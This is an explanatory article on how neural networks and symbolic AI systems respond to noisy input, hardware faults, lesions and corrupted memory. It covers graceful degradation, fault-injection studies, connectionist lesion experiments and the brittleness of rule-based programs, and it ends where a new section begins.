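# How neural networks and symbolic systems fail under noise, damage and changed memory

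## What counts as noise, damage and changed memory

Artificial intelligence programs store knowledge in two main ways. A symbolic system, such as an expert system, a logic program or conventional software, stores it as discrete facts, rules or instructions and works by matching and rewriting them. A neural network consists of simple units joined by numerical weights, and it stores knowledge in those weights, which are set by training. Since the 1980s cognitive scientists have argued over which kind better models the human mind, and part of that argument concerns what happens to each when something goes wrong inside it.

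The traditional claim is that a neural network gets gradually worse when it receives noisy input or loses some of its parts, but its answers stay roughly appropriate. On the same view, a symbolic system stops altogether or produces nonsense when a little of its memory changes. The gradual pattern is usually called graceful degradation, meaning that performance falls roughly in proportion to the disturbance, with no sudden collapse. Brittleness is collapse or nonsense after a small disturbance, or just outside the system's intended domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, an entry on the movement that explains the mind by neural networks, describes the contrast in much the same terms.

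Critics raise two objections. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 defence of symbolic theories of mind, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, makes the implementation objection that resistance to damage depends on the underlying hardware, so a symbolic system on suitable hardware could have it too. The spare-capacity objection is that networks withstand damage only if they have spare capacity or have been trained to do so. Biswas and Venkatesh, in *The Devil and the Network* (1990), called the robustness of networks a "folk theorem" and examined it formally. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning* used a character-recognition network to show that tolerance requires a suitable training method.

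Fodor and Pylyshyn also list complaints made against symbolic models at the time, two of which are easy to confuse. One is that conventional computers are acutely sensitive to damage and noise. The other is that a rule-based program usually does nothing when no stored rule matches the task, which can happen on an intact machine given an unfamiliar input. Evidence for one complaint is therefore not evidence for the other.

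### One task, done both ways

Suppose a program must decide whether an animal is a bird. The symbolic version has one rule: if the animal has feathers, has a beak and lays eggs, then it is a bird. A symbolic system draws conclusions from a store of facts and rules called a knowledge base. Here it holds this rule and facts such as "the sparrow has feathers". The program compares the facts about the sparrow with the rule's three conditions. If all three match, the rule fires and the program adds the fact "the sparrow is a bird". If one is missing, the rule does not fire, and the user sees whatever the programmer chose for that case, such as "no", "unknown" or a blank.

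The network version uses 100 small cues, such as wing shape, song, light bones and nest-building. Each cue $x_i$ is 1 if the animal shows it and 0 if not. The program multiplies each cue by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i x_i, \qquad \text{bird if } s \geq 50.$$

If every weight is 1, a sparrow that shows 80 of the cues scores 80 and counts as a bird. A penguin is less typical but still counts as a bird with a score of 60, while a bat, with a score of 30, does not.

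This network has a single deciding unit, which is enough to define the terms. Real networks have many units in layers, and they usually learn distributed representations during training, in which each item is a pattern over many units that also help represent other items.

The two versions are more alike than they look, because a threshold unit can act as a logical rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how lowering the threshold turns a unit that needs all its inputs into one that needs only one of them. If feathers, beak and eggs each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 3, the unit computes the bird rule exactly. The remaining difference from the 100-cue version is slack, the margin above the threshold. The sparrow meets exactly the three conditions the rule requires, but it has 80 cues in the 100-cue version, which requires only 50. Much of the disagreement between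 the two sides is about whether slack or the style of storage accounts for graceful degradation.

### Where a disturbance can strike

There are four places, and each exists in both versions of the task.

| Place | Three-condition rule | Weighted sum of 100 cues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An observer reports "no beak" for a sparrow | Some cues arrive as 0 when they should be 1 |
| Stored contents | A fact disappears, the rule loses a condition, or an instruction in the matching program changes | A weight changes from 1 to 0.5 |
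| Components | The memory chip that holds the rule fails | A unit that supplies a cue goes dead |
| Value in mid-computation | The mark "beak: matched" flips to "not matched" | The running sum drops from 64 to 0 |

In ordinary usage, "noise" refers to the top row, though engineers also use the word for stray signals inside a circuit. Neural network researchers call it a lesion when they deliberately remove or disturb units or weights to see what the network can still do. The drop from 64 to 0 takes only one bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes 1 or the reverse, because 64 in binary is a 1 followed by six zeros. A bit flip is the typical soft error, a temporary hardware fault that does not damage the hardware.

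An error in a stored weight distorts every later answer that uses the weight until it is repaired, while an error in a temporary value, such as a running sum, spoils only one answer. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a study of networks on small devices, therefore disturbs weights and intermediate values in separate trials. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) isolates temporary errors more strictly, during language model training. Its tool flips chosen bits in an input just before a matrix-multiplication instruction runs and restores them right after, which confines the corruption to that computation.

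But such a temporary error can have lasting effects. Training computes new weights from intermediate values, so an error in those values can end up in the weights. A symbolic program has the same problem when it draws a false conclusion and stores it in the knowledge base as a fact.

Memory can also change while nothing is running. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports that electromagnetic pulses fired at a plug-in chip for neural networks could corrupt a loaded model while the chip was idle. Checking a model only when it is loaded would miss this corruption.

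### Masked, silently wrong, crashed

Engineers distinguish the cause of a problem from its effects. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of the system's state that has gone wrong, and a failure as the delivery of wrong service to the user. Many errors never cause a failure. Sometimes they are stopped by redundancy, which means extra copies, units or checks beyond what the task needs when nothing fails. Avižienis and colleagues note that redundancy can be unintentional. At other times the program overwrites the wrong part of the state before using it, or never uses it at all.

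An error inside the system can have three outcomes. If the output is still correct, the error is masked. If the output is wrong but the program doesn't crash or give a warning, the error is silent. The third outcome is a crash, and this group includes programs that hang and never finish.

The same change can have different outcomes for different inputs. If "has feathers" is removed from the bird rule, the system still classifies a sparrow as a bird, so the change is masked for the sparrow. But it now also classifies a turtle as a bird, because a turtle has a beak and lays eggs, and it gives no warning of the error. In the network, changing a cue's weight has no effect on animals that lack the cue, because the program multiplies that weight by zero. A report that a system masked some share of its errors therefore applies only to the inputs that the experimenters tried.

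Fault injection, the standard method here, means introducing errors on purpose and recording their effect on the output. In *BitIR*, Dunlavy, Papka and Lan (2026) apply it to scientific programs on graphics processors, the chips that also do most AI computation. They run each program undisturbed to get a reference output, then flip one bit, run it again and compare the two outputs. If the numerical outputs agree to within 0.00001, the error counts as masked. A complete but different output counts as silent corruption. A run counts as a failure if it stops abnormally or takes more than 200 seconds; normal runs average under 35. The comparison is necessary because a program can finish normally with wrong results, or report an error and still produce the right ones.

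This sorting is a little coarse for neural networks. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) separates runs in which only the output numbers change from runs in which the classification changes too. If the sparrow's score falls from 80 to 79, the network still gives the right answer. The tolerance in *BitIR* would class the changed score as silent corruption, while a researcher who checks only the answer would count the fault as masked, so masking rates from studies with different criteria can't be compared directly. Chips with built-in protection need a further category. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which studies a neural network chip for satellites, distinguishes faults that the hardware detected and corrected from faults that had no effect anyway. Faults with no effect were the great majority of the 100,000 that its simulation injected in each scenario.

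### Random and worst-case disturbance

Disturbances can be random, such as those caused by cosmic rays, or targeted to do the most harm. Attackers search for the most harmful change, as do researchers who want to find a system's limits.

In the toy network, deleting a weight means setting it to 0. An attacker who deletes only weights that matter for the sparrow needs 31 deletions to lower its score from 80 to 49, below the threshold. Random deletion takes about 39 on average, because only four in five deletions remove a weight that matters. If the attacker may also change weights to any value, one change is enough, because changing a single weight from 1 to −40 lowers the sparrow's score to 39. "Worst case" therefore means little unless the allowed changes are stated. For the rule, random and chosen deletions have the same effect, since losing any one of the sparrow's three facts stops the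 rule from firing.

Experimenters who want to measure the effect of random faults usually test a sample of them. *RAPID-DNN* corrupts each weight or intermediate value independently with the same fixed probability, then repeats the trial with new locations. Sampling reduces the computation needed, which is the purpose of *TreeFI* (2026), a method for estimating a network's reliability from fewer injections. But sampling is more likely to miss rare, severe faults. Dunlavy and colleagues instead tried every bit position at all 1,135 program locations they could match across three makes of processor, because a sparse sample can miss differences concentrated in a few places. An exhaustive test like this gives both the average and the worst effect of a single fault, but it doesn't cover combinations of faults.

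A degradation curve plots performance, such as the share of animals classified correctly, against the size of the disturbance, such as the share of weights deleted. The curve falls gradually if the system degrades gracefully and drops sharply if it is brittle.

The shape of the curve depends on what is averaged. The sparrow alone gives no slope, because the answer switches from "bird" to "not a bird" as soon as the score drops below 50. A slope appears when the test covers many animals with different margins. The penguin, which starts at 60, falls below 50 after about 18 random deletions, and the sparrow after about 39. A knowledge base with a separate rule for each of 1,000 species would also give a slope, because each lost rule would remove one species. Averaging over repeated trials can also mislead, because a score of 50 percent may mean that every damaged copy gets half the answers right,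 or that half the copies get all of them right and the other half get none. Only the spread of the individual runs distinguishes the two cases.

### Why "a small change" has no common size

The two kinds of system are hard to compare on the horizontal axis. Dunlavy and colleagues set three conditions for a fair comparison between processors. The inputs must be the same, the fault must be at the same bit position in an equivalent part of the program, and the results must be judged in the same way. Even under those conditions, identical faults had different outcomes. Intel's processors masked faults most often but hung more when they did not, and NVIDIA's had more open failures. The first and third conditions are easy enough to meet when comparing a rule base with a neural network, but the second is hard to meet because nothing in a rule base is equivalent to a weight.

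Deleting one item does a different amount of damage depending on what the item is. In the toy example, one weight is a hundredth of what the network has stored about birds, one rule is the symbolic version's entire definition of a bird, and one fact concerns a single animal.

Even when damage is counted in bits, the comparison depends on how the flips are distributed. Written as "if feathers and beak and eggs then bird", the rule has 39 characters, or 312 bits at 8 bits per character. A hundred weights at 32 bits each take up 3,200 bits. If every bit has the same chance of flipping, as under steady radiation, the weights get about ten flips for each one in the rule. If each version gets exactly one flip, the fraction of bits damaged is about ten times larger in the rule. The effect of a flip also differs between the two. One flipped bit can turn "beak" into "beck", which matches no fact,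 so the rule never fires again. In a weight of 1, a flip may change the value by about a ten-millionth or make it enormous, depending on the bit.

Bits and weights within a single network also differ in how much they matter. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) tested the layers of DistilBERT, a small language model, on finding names in text. The earliest layers were the least robust. In the deeper layers, the sign of each weight mattered most, and removing the exact sizes of the weights did not reduce accuracy. Single-bit flips are convenient for experiments, but they are not typical of hardware damage. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a graphics processor, and most of the bit-flip patterns in the corrupted values involved more than one bit.

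Experiments also differ in which parts of a system they leave intact. A neural network on a computer is run by a conventional program, with instructions that multiply and add the weights and addresses that locate them in memory. A lesion study that deletes weights leaves that program intact. If another experiment corrupts the instructions of a rule-based program and the network does better, part of the reason may be that only the rule-based system had its code damaged.

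How to match the disturbances depends on the question. An engineer choosing a system for a satellite can expose a neural network and a symbolic system to the same rate of flips per bit and count the failures, whatever their cause. A researcher comparing the two ways of storing knowledge needs disturbances that destroy the same amount of knowledge in each system, and therefore needs some measure of how much knowledge a weight, a fact or a rule carries.

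## The case that neural networks degrade gradually

Connectionists, who use neural networks to explain the mind, argue that in a network with distributed representations, each weight stores a small part of many items of knowledge. Losing one weight therefore makes many answers slightly worse without removing any of them.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, list graceful degradation among the attractions of networks, along with likeness to the brain, memory searchable by content, the capacity to learn, and the handling of soft constraints. Soft constraints count for or against an answer without settling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two camps of connectionists. Implementational connectionists think that the brain's network runs a symbolic processor. Radical connectionists want to drop symbolic processing from cognitive science, and they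 cite graceful degradation as a feature of human intelligence that symbolic theories explain poorly.

In its strongest form, the radical claim is that neural networks degrade gradually without any added protection against errors. Engineers help ordinary software survive errors by adding checks, spare copies or a recovery routine. On the connectionist view, a network needs none of these because the ordinary process of computing an answer already absorbs errors. Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply that damage resistance is a fact about hardware addresses whether symbolic systems could have it too, but doesn't dispute this account of how networks achieve it.

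### Adding up many small contributions

The toy bird network shows the basic effect. Dividing its numbers by 100 gives each of the 100 cues a weight of 0.01 and sets the threshold at 0.5. A bird that shows every cue scores 1.00. If 10 weights drop to zero, the score is 0.90. If 40 do, it is 0.60 and the answer is still "bird". The answer changes only when the 51st weight drops to zero.

Noise does even less harm than deletion. Suppose every weight receives its own random error, with a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the weight itself. Taken singly, the weights are now close to useless, and about one in six even has the wrong sign. But the errors are independent, so they partly cancel in the sum. For a bird that shows $n$ cues, with weights of size $w$ and errors of standard deviation $\sigma$,

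$$\text{score} = nw, \qquad \text{standard deviation of the score} = \sigma\sqrt{n}.$$

The score grows with $n$, while the noise grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 cues, the score is 1.00 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Pushing the score below 0.5 would take an error of five standard deviations, which occurs in about one in 3.5 million noisy copies of the network.

Animals with fewer cues have less room:

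| Animal | Cues shown | Score | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird with every cue | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Sparrow | 80 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Penguin | 60 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1 in 10 |
| Bat (not a bird) | 30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 in 8,000 |

So as noise increases, the network makes errors about penguins long before it makes errors about sparrows. When connectionists say that a damaged network's answers stay appropriate, they mean that the errors begin with the borderline cases.

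The arithmetic depends on the errors being independent and the weights being about equal. If the same random error affected all 100 weights, nothing would cancel, and the noise in the score would have a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.1. If one cue had a weight of 0.6 and the other 99 shared the remaining 0.4, losing that cue would reduce the score to 0.4 and change the answer. Critics who raise the spare-capacity objection dispute that training spreads weights evenly by default.

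### Several items in the same weights

The bird network stores only one category. Connectionists make the stronger claim that many items can share the same weights and still survive damage. A pattern associator, a simple network that links one set of patterns to another, shows how this can work.

Suppose four input units represent how a bird looks and four output units represent its call, with each unit at +1 or −1. A sparrow's look is (+1, −1, −1, +1) and its call is (−1, −1, +1, +1). The network stores the pair by setting the weight between each input unit and each output unit to a quarter of the product of their values. This is a version of a learning rule the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together. When the sparrow's look appears on the input units, each output unit receives four contributions of +¼ or four of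 −¼, which add up to exactly the correct value of +1 or −1.

If one input unit fails, all four outputs fall to three quarters of their proper strength but keep the right sign. If a single weight is lost, one output weakens and the other three do not change.

The same 16 weights can also store a crow, whose look is (−1, +1, −1, +1) and whose call is (−1, +1, +1, −1). Storing it adds new weights to the old ones, so that eight of the 16 cancel to zero and the other eight become +0.5 or −0.5. Each look still produces its own call perfectly because the two looks are uncorrelated, meaning that their unit-by-unit products sum to zero.

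Losing one of the eight remaining weights now halves the strength of one output unit for both the sparrow and the crow, so both calls get a little worse but neither is lost. In a list with a separate entry for each bird, damage to the sparrow's entry would have destroyed the sparrow's call and left the crow's intact. Distributed storage spreads the harm across both birds but does not eliminate it. Adding the second bird also reduced the number of weights supporting each output unit from four to two, and losing both leaves that unit blank for both birds.

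### Settling on a stored pattern

The networks so far compute their answer in a single pass. Others feed their output back in and repeat the calculation until it stops changing, which gives them a chance to correct errors along the way. The standard example is the Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield. Every unit connects to every other, and each unit $i$ has a state $s_i$ of +1 or −1. To store a set of patterns $p^1, p^2, \ldots$, the weight between two units adds up the products of their values in each pattern:

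$$w_{ij} = \sum_{\mu} p_i^{\mu} p_j^{\mu}.$$

To retrieve a pattern, start the units in some state, such as a noisy version of it. Each unit then adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} s_j, \qquad s_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(h_i).$$

A network of 100 units that stores one pattern can recover it from a cue in which 20 units are wrong. Each wrong unit receives input from the 99 others, of which 80 push it towards its stored value and 19 push it away, for a net push of 61 in the right direction. Each correct unit gets a net push of 59 to stay as it is, so one round of updates restores the whole pattern. If random damage removes half of each unit's connections, the net push falls to about 30, give or take 5, and the network still recovers the whole pattern.

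Recall gets harder as the network stores more patterns. With ten unrelated patterns stored, the other nine add random interference with a standard deviation of about 30, against the push of 60. After one round, about 2 units in 100 are wrong, down from 20 in the cue. If half the connections are also removed, the push falls to 30 and the interference to about 21, and about 8 units are wrong, which is still far fewer than in the cue. If the number of patterns keeps growing, the interference eventually overwhelms the push and the network settles into a state other than the stored pattern.

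A stable state of this kind is called an attractor, because nearby states move towards it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen reproduce a 1986 passage in which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, three leading connectionists, describe the process in terms of inference. Each connection acts as a weak rule of thumb linking two small features, and a stable pattern breaks fewer of these rules than its neighbours. Remembering and guessing then use the same process, so, they write, "there is no sharp distinction between genuine memory and plausible reconstruction." This helps when the cue is noisy, but it also means that a damaged network can settle on a well-formed pattern it never stored, with no sign that anything went wrong.

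Bechtel and Abrahamsen tested a noisy cue on McClelland's Jets and Sharks network, which stores the age, education, marital status and occupation of 27 members of two fictional gangs. They tried to retrieve George, who is in his twenties, by describing him as a divorced Jet in his thirties with a junior high school education. Nobody in the network fits that description. After 70 cycles of updating, the most active person units were those for George and Jim, who have identical properties, each with an activation of 0.31. The unit for Al, who is in his thirties but married, had an activation of 0.30.

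The network did find the best match to a faulty cue, though by a narrow margin. But it gives each gang member his own unit instead of using distributed storage, so deleting George's unit deletes the only link between his name and his properties. A network can therefore tolerate noisy input without tolerating damage.

### Lesion experiments

In 1987, Sejnowski and Rosenberg presented NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. They trained it on English text paired with a phonetic code for a speech synthesizer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its output began as random noise, then became something like babbling, and finally fairly good pronunciation, including of text outside the training data. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also randomly changed the trained weights, and NETtalk became a standard example of gradual decline in performance.

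The network's internal workings fit that reputation. Analysis of its hidden units, the ones between input and output, found no single unit for vowels or for consonants. Vowels produced one characteristic pattern across all the hidden units, and consonants produced another. These patterns emerged from training, which supports the claim that networks develop distributed storage without anyone designing it. It also means there was no single vowel unit for damage to destroy. The analysis does not show how large the margins were, which determines how much damage a network can take.

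Hinton and Sejnowski's *Learning and relearning in Boltzmann machines* (1986) damaged a network and then retrained it. A Boltzmann machine resembles a Hopfield network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. In a toy version of reading, the network linked the letters of a word to a set of meaning features. A recent re-implementation, cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, has 30 letter units, 20 units in the middle and 30 meaning units, though these numbers may differ from the original's. It learns 20 arbitrary pairs of words and meanings. The experimenter then sets a random half of the weights to zero and retrains the network on 18 of the pairs. Accuracy on the other two also partly recovers, although the network has had no further practice on them.

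A two-weight example shows how retraining on one item can partly restore another. Suppose both weights should be 1. Item A's output is the first weight, so it should be 1. Item B's output is the sum of both weights, so it should be 2. If damage sets both weights to 0, both outputs fall to 0. Retraining on A alone restores the first weight, which raises B's output from 0 to 1 without any practice on B. The effect depends on overlap, so an item that shared no weights with A would have gained nothing. It also holds only on average. If damage had changed the weights to 1.5 and 0.5, B's output would still have been correct by chance, and retraining on A would have made it worse.

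People who relearn some words of a forgotten language seem to recover others. Stone and Jupp, in *Free-Lunch Learning*, connect this finding to neural networks and say they prove that such recovery is a necessary consequence of storing associations as distributed representations. This implies that accuracy right after a lesion understates what the network still has, because much of the information behind a wrong answer can still be in the weights.

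In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) retrained a damaged network that mapped written words to meanings. How much the network recovered, and how far the relearning spread to untrained words, varied considerably with the location of the damage. Retraining on words with meanings unusual for their category helped the untrained words more than retraining on typical ones. Plaut suggested this as a surprising strategy for choosing words in patient therapy. The location of damage also matters in newer networks such as DistilBERT.

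The most influential lesion study was also about reading. In work first appearing in 1989, Hinton and Shallice trained a network to map the spellings of words to their meanings, then damaged it by cutting a small share of the connections, removing a small share of the units, or adding random noise to the units' activity. The damaged network made errors characteristic of acquired dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. People with one form of it, deep dyslexia, may read a word aloud as another word with a related meaning.

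Attractors explain why the errors were orderly. Each known word has an attractor, and words with similar meanings have attractors near one another. Damage distorts the landscape, so a word's starting point may lead to a neighbour's attractor, and the network then produces a real word related to the right one. Reproducing the errors that patients make is a more specific success than reproducing a smooth decline in accuracy, because many kinds of system could lose a few percent of their answers at a time, but far fewer would make those errors. Each wrong answer is a different, complete word rather than a slightly worse version of the right one, so the network degrades gradually only in how often it makes such errors.

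If three different lesions all gave the same result, it was natural to conclude that the kind of damage did not matter. Later work supported this. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice found equivalent deficits in models of deep dyslexia whether they cut connections, removed units or added noise to the weights. In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater compared five kinds of damage in networks that learned rules with exceptions, and attributed the differences to random variation between lesions. They concluded that, in larger networks, multiplying every weight by the same number below 1 was the least noisy approximation to the other kinds of damage. Many modellers then used only one kind of damage and treated it as representative of damage in general.

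### Different kinds of damage

Guest, Caso and Cooper tested that assumption in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (2020). They had reason to doubt it because earlier work suggested that the kind of damage matters a great deal. In 2007, Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used a single network to model two brain diseases that impair knowledge of objects. Cutting connections caused a general loss of knowledge, as in semantic dementia. Adding noise to the weights impaired knowledge of animals more than knowledge of artefacts such as tools and vehicles, as in patients with encephalitis caused by the herpes simplex virus.

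Guest and colleagues used the same type of network, in which a central hub of units connects what an object looks like, what it is called and what people say about it. Each network learned 48 objects, each described by 216 features that were present or absent. The team trained 20 networks on each of two similar-looking training sets, one that came with published software for the model and one they generated from a template in an earlier description of it. They damaged each network ten times at every level of severity and tested whether it could name the objects. They supplied an object's visual features, let the network settle, and took the most active name unit as its answer if that unit's activity exceeded 0.5.

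They then repeated the tests on a quite different network, Botvinick and Plaut's 2004 model of routine action, which produces the steps of making tea or coffee one at a time. Its memory of where it is in the task comes from connections that feed the hidden units' activity back in at the next step. They trained 12 networks, ran each 500 times per task, and added a fifth kind of damage, noise in the units' activity.

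| Kind of damage | Naming, first training set | Naming, second training set | Tea and coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | Animals and artefacts equally hurt | Artefacts hurt more | Errors mostly between subtasks |
| Adding noise to weights | Animals hurt more | Animals hurt more, by a smaller margin | Same |
| Removing units | Animals hurt very slightly more | Artefacts hurt slightly more | Same |
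| Scaling down all weights | Animals hurt slightly more | Artefacts hurt slightly more | No errors up to a threshold, then missing subtasks |
| Adding noise to activity | Not tested | Not tested | Errors mostly between subtasks |

With the first training set, the naming results matched those of Lambon Ralph and colleagues. With the second, removing connections had the opposite effect to weight noise. Guest and colleagues measured the gap between animals and artefacts as the area between their accuracy curves. Under weight noise, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap was 0.068 to 0.079 with the first set and 0.014 to 0.026 with the second. Removing connections gave a gap of 0.016 to 0.022 in the opposite direction with the second set, and no gap distinguishable from zero with the first.

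To check that the second set was not a fluke, they generated 19 more from the same template. The results for weight noise and for removing connections mostly held up. Those for removing units and for scaling did not clearly favour either category, so those two rows of the table deserve less confidence.

They traced much of the difference between the training sets to the number of features each animal had, which nobody had treated as important. Animals averaged about 42 features in the first set and about 36 in the second, while the average for artefacts hardly differed. Extra features help when connections are lost, because more evidence remains. But animals are also more alike than artefacts, which makes them easier to confuse. In the first set these two effects happened to balance, so the apparently general loss after cutting connections was partly a product of the training data.

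The tea and coffee model behaved differently. Four of the five kinds of damage had the same effects. Mild damage of these kinds made the model skip whole subtasks or add ones that didn't belong, mostly at the points where one subtask ends and another begins. When making coffee, it tended to skip a subtask, such as adding cream, and when making tea, it tended to add one that belonged to coffee. Guest and colleagues explain this by capture, in which a damaged routine switches to a similar one, much as a damaged reading network produces a neighbouring word. Only more severe damage disrupted the actions within a subtask.

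Scaling was the exception, because it made performance decline abruptly. The network made no errors in coffee making when its weights were multiplied by a number above 0.88, but it left out subtasks below that. For tea the limit was 0.49. In the naming model, performance was consistently perfect or nearly so with a multiplier above 0.75 and consistently at its lowest level below 0.55. A network can therefore tolerate losing a quarter of every weight but fail almost completely when it loses somewhat more.

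The toy network suggests why. Noise and random deletions affect different weights differently, so their effects partly cancel. Scaling changes every weight by the same proportion, so its effects don't cancel. When every weight is at 51 percent of its old value, a bird that shows all 100 cues scores 0.51 and passes. At 49 percent it fails, and so does every other bird. Scaling also lowers the evidence without lowering the threshold, because lesion studies conventionally don't alter the bias weights, which act as the units' thresholds. Guest and colleagues followed this convention.

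Removing connections both scales down a unit's input and adds noise to it. If each connection disappears independently with probability $q$, the expected input is $(1-q)$ times what it was, as if the weights had been scaled, but the actual input varies randomly around that value depending on which connections are lost. In a large network whose contributions mostly have the same sign, this variation is relatively small, which fits Bullinaria and Chater's finding that scaling approximates the other lesions. But Guest and colleagues found that the weights in the naming model were almost evenly split between positive and negative. When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the variation can be bigger than their sum, and deleting connections then acts more like adding noise than like scaling down the weights.

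The kind of lesion therefore affects both the shape of the curve and which knowledge is lost first. Accuracy in the naming model fell as damage became more severe under all four kinds of lesion and with both training sets. This is consistent with the connectionists' central observation, but results from a few kinds of lesion don't establish how networks respond to damage in general. The experiments support the claim that a trained network with many contributions to each answer tolerates moderate damage that is random and independent across its weights or units. Claims about any other damage need their own tests, on a stated training set, because a network that keeps working after losing 5 percent of its connections at random may still fail abruptly under damage that random deletions never produce.

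## The case that symbolic systems are brittle

The other half of the traditional claim is that symbolic systems lack anything like the summed evidence that protects a network from damage. Much of this case comes from people who built such systems and described programs that collapse after a small internal change, or that give absurd answers, even when undamaged, to cases their designers did not foresee. Three ordinary features of symbolic programs cause these failures: they match symbols exactly, reach conclusions through chains of steps, and find things in memory by address.

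### Exact matching

The toy bird rule fires only if all three of its facts survive, so if each survives independently with probability $q$, the rule fires with probability $q^3$. When one fact in ten disappears, that probability is 0.73, and for a rule with ten conditions it would be 0.35. At the same rate of loss in the 100-cue network, the sparrow would lose about 8 of its 80 cues and stay far above the threshold of 50. The rule, by contrast, gives the same result for an animal that meets two of the three conditions as for one that meets none.

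A misspelling does as much harm as a deletion, because a symbolic program checks only whether two symbols are identical, so "beck" is no closer to "beak" than "Tuesday" is. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) illustrate this in *CYC* with a medical rule. If a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has x. They then rewrite the rule with arbitrary labels: if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, conclude F002(B,C). The program runs both versions the same way, since words like "doctor" and "patient" carry meaning only for the people who read them. It therefore cannot work out what a damaged word was supposed to be.

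Losing a fact can also produce a false conclusion. Many programs treat anything they cannot find in the knowledge base as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, illustrates its appeal with a database of things that can fly. Nobody has to enter that camels cannot fly, because the program infers this when it finds no statement that they can. But if the database loses the statement that airplanes can fly, the program will infer that they cannot.

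### Chains of steps

Symbolic programs often use the conclusion of one rule as a condition of the next. If a conclusion needs all $n$ steps of a derivation, and each step independently stays intact with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{conclusion survives}) = p^n.$$

If each step succeeds with probability $p = 0.99$, a 20-step derivation succeeds with probability 0.82 and a 100-step one with probability 0.37. For the 100-step derivation to succeed with probability 0.9, each step could fail at most about once in 950 times.

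The formula applies only when there is a single route to the conclusion. With two 100-step routes that share no steps, the probability that at least one survives is 0.60. Some symbolic systems look for several routes. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) describes how Cyc, a very large knowledge base of everyday facts, weighs arguments for and against a statement instead of relying on a single line of reasoning.

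But separate routes often depend on the same general facts. Panton and colleagues show part of Cyc's proof that the planet Earth cannot run a marathon, which relies on a more general proof that inanimate objects cannot. Storing the general fact once avoids the need for separate entries for planets, chairs and rocks, but losing it removes the answer for all of them.

### Addresses and instructions

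A conventional computer finds each item in memory by a number, its address. Programs store many of these addresses as pointers, which they follow to find the next item. Suppose the bird rule's three conditions are stored at addresses 2,048 (feathers), 2,056 (beak) and 2,064 (eggs), and each record holds a pointer to the next. The pointer in the beak record is 2,064, which in binary is 2,048 plus 16.

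The effect of a bit flip in that pointer depends on which bit it hits:

| Bit that flips | New address | What happens when the program checks a sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| The bit worth 16 | 2,048 | It returns to the feathers record and checks feathers and beak forever |
| The bit worth 2,048 | 16 | It reads unrelated data as if it were a condition |
| The bit worth about a billion | About a billion | It probably asks for memory it may not use, and the operating system stops it |

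None of these flips changes the result for a bat, because the bat fails the feathers condition before the program reaches the damaged pointer. For the sparrow, the results range from a hang to a crash, and the size of the change in the address does not predict which will occur. Neighbouring addresses may hold a rule about birds and a list of phone numbers, so an address close to the right one is no better than one far away.

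Changed instructions can do wider damage. In the machine code of Intel processors, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit. Suppose the matching program compares each condition with the animal's record and jumps to "rule fails" if they are not equal. If that bit flips, the program jumps to "rule fails" when they are equal instead. The bird rule now rejects sparrows and accepts bats, which have no feathers or beak and do not lay eggs. Every other rule that uses the same matching program also goes wrong, although the knowledge base has not changed.

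This mechanism is the most destructive of the three, but it distinguishes symbolic systems from neural networks the least, because the software that runs a neural network is vulnerable to the same faults.

### Dijkstra's single bit

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described this fragility in a 1988 lecture, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. He argued that with most familiar devices, small changes have small effects. A violinist who slightly misplaces a finger, for example, plays slightly out of tune. In a program, by contrast, "changes of a single bit" can have "the most drastic consequences." Dijkstra added that computing has no useful measure of change by which small changes have small effects, and that it never will.

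He was concerned with how people should write programs, but the argument has a consequence for testing. A carpenter who tries a hammer on the smallest and largest nails can assume that it will work on those in between, but a programmer whose program works on two inputs cannot assume that it will work on the inputs between them.

Dijkstra claimed that a single bit flip *can* be drastic, which one example is enough to prove, but he did not say how often this happens. *Correctness Attraction* (Danglot, Preux and colleagues, 2016) quotes his sentence and tests a stronger reading, in which a program is like a ball balanced on a hilltop. About two thirds of the disturbed runs still gave the correct output. Dijkstra also applied the claim to all digitally encoded information, which would include the weights of a neural network stored on a computer. He added in brackets that redundancy and error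 correction do not essentially change the picture, but he gave no argument for this. Error correction can make most single flips harmless, even if it doesn't change what happens when one goes uncorrected.

McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, saw a related difficulty in how programs might learn. Computing theory guarantees that a program can represent any behaviour a computer can carry out, but it doesn't provide a way to represent behaviours so that small changes in behaviour correspond to small changes in the program. He thought the existing ways of changing programs amounted to "education by brain surgery." A neural network comes closer to what he wanted, because a small change to one weight usually changes the output only a little.

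### Expert systems outside their domain

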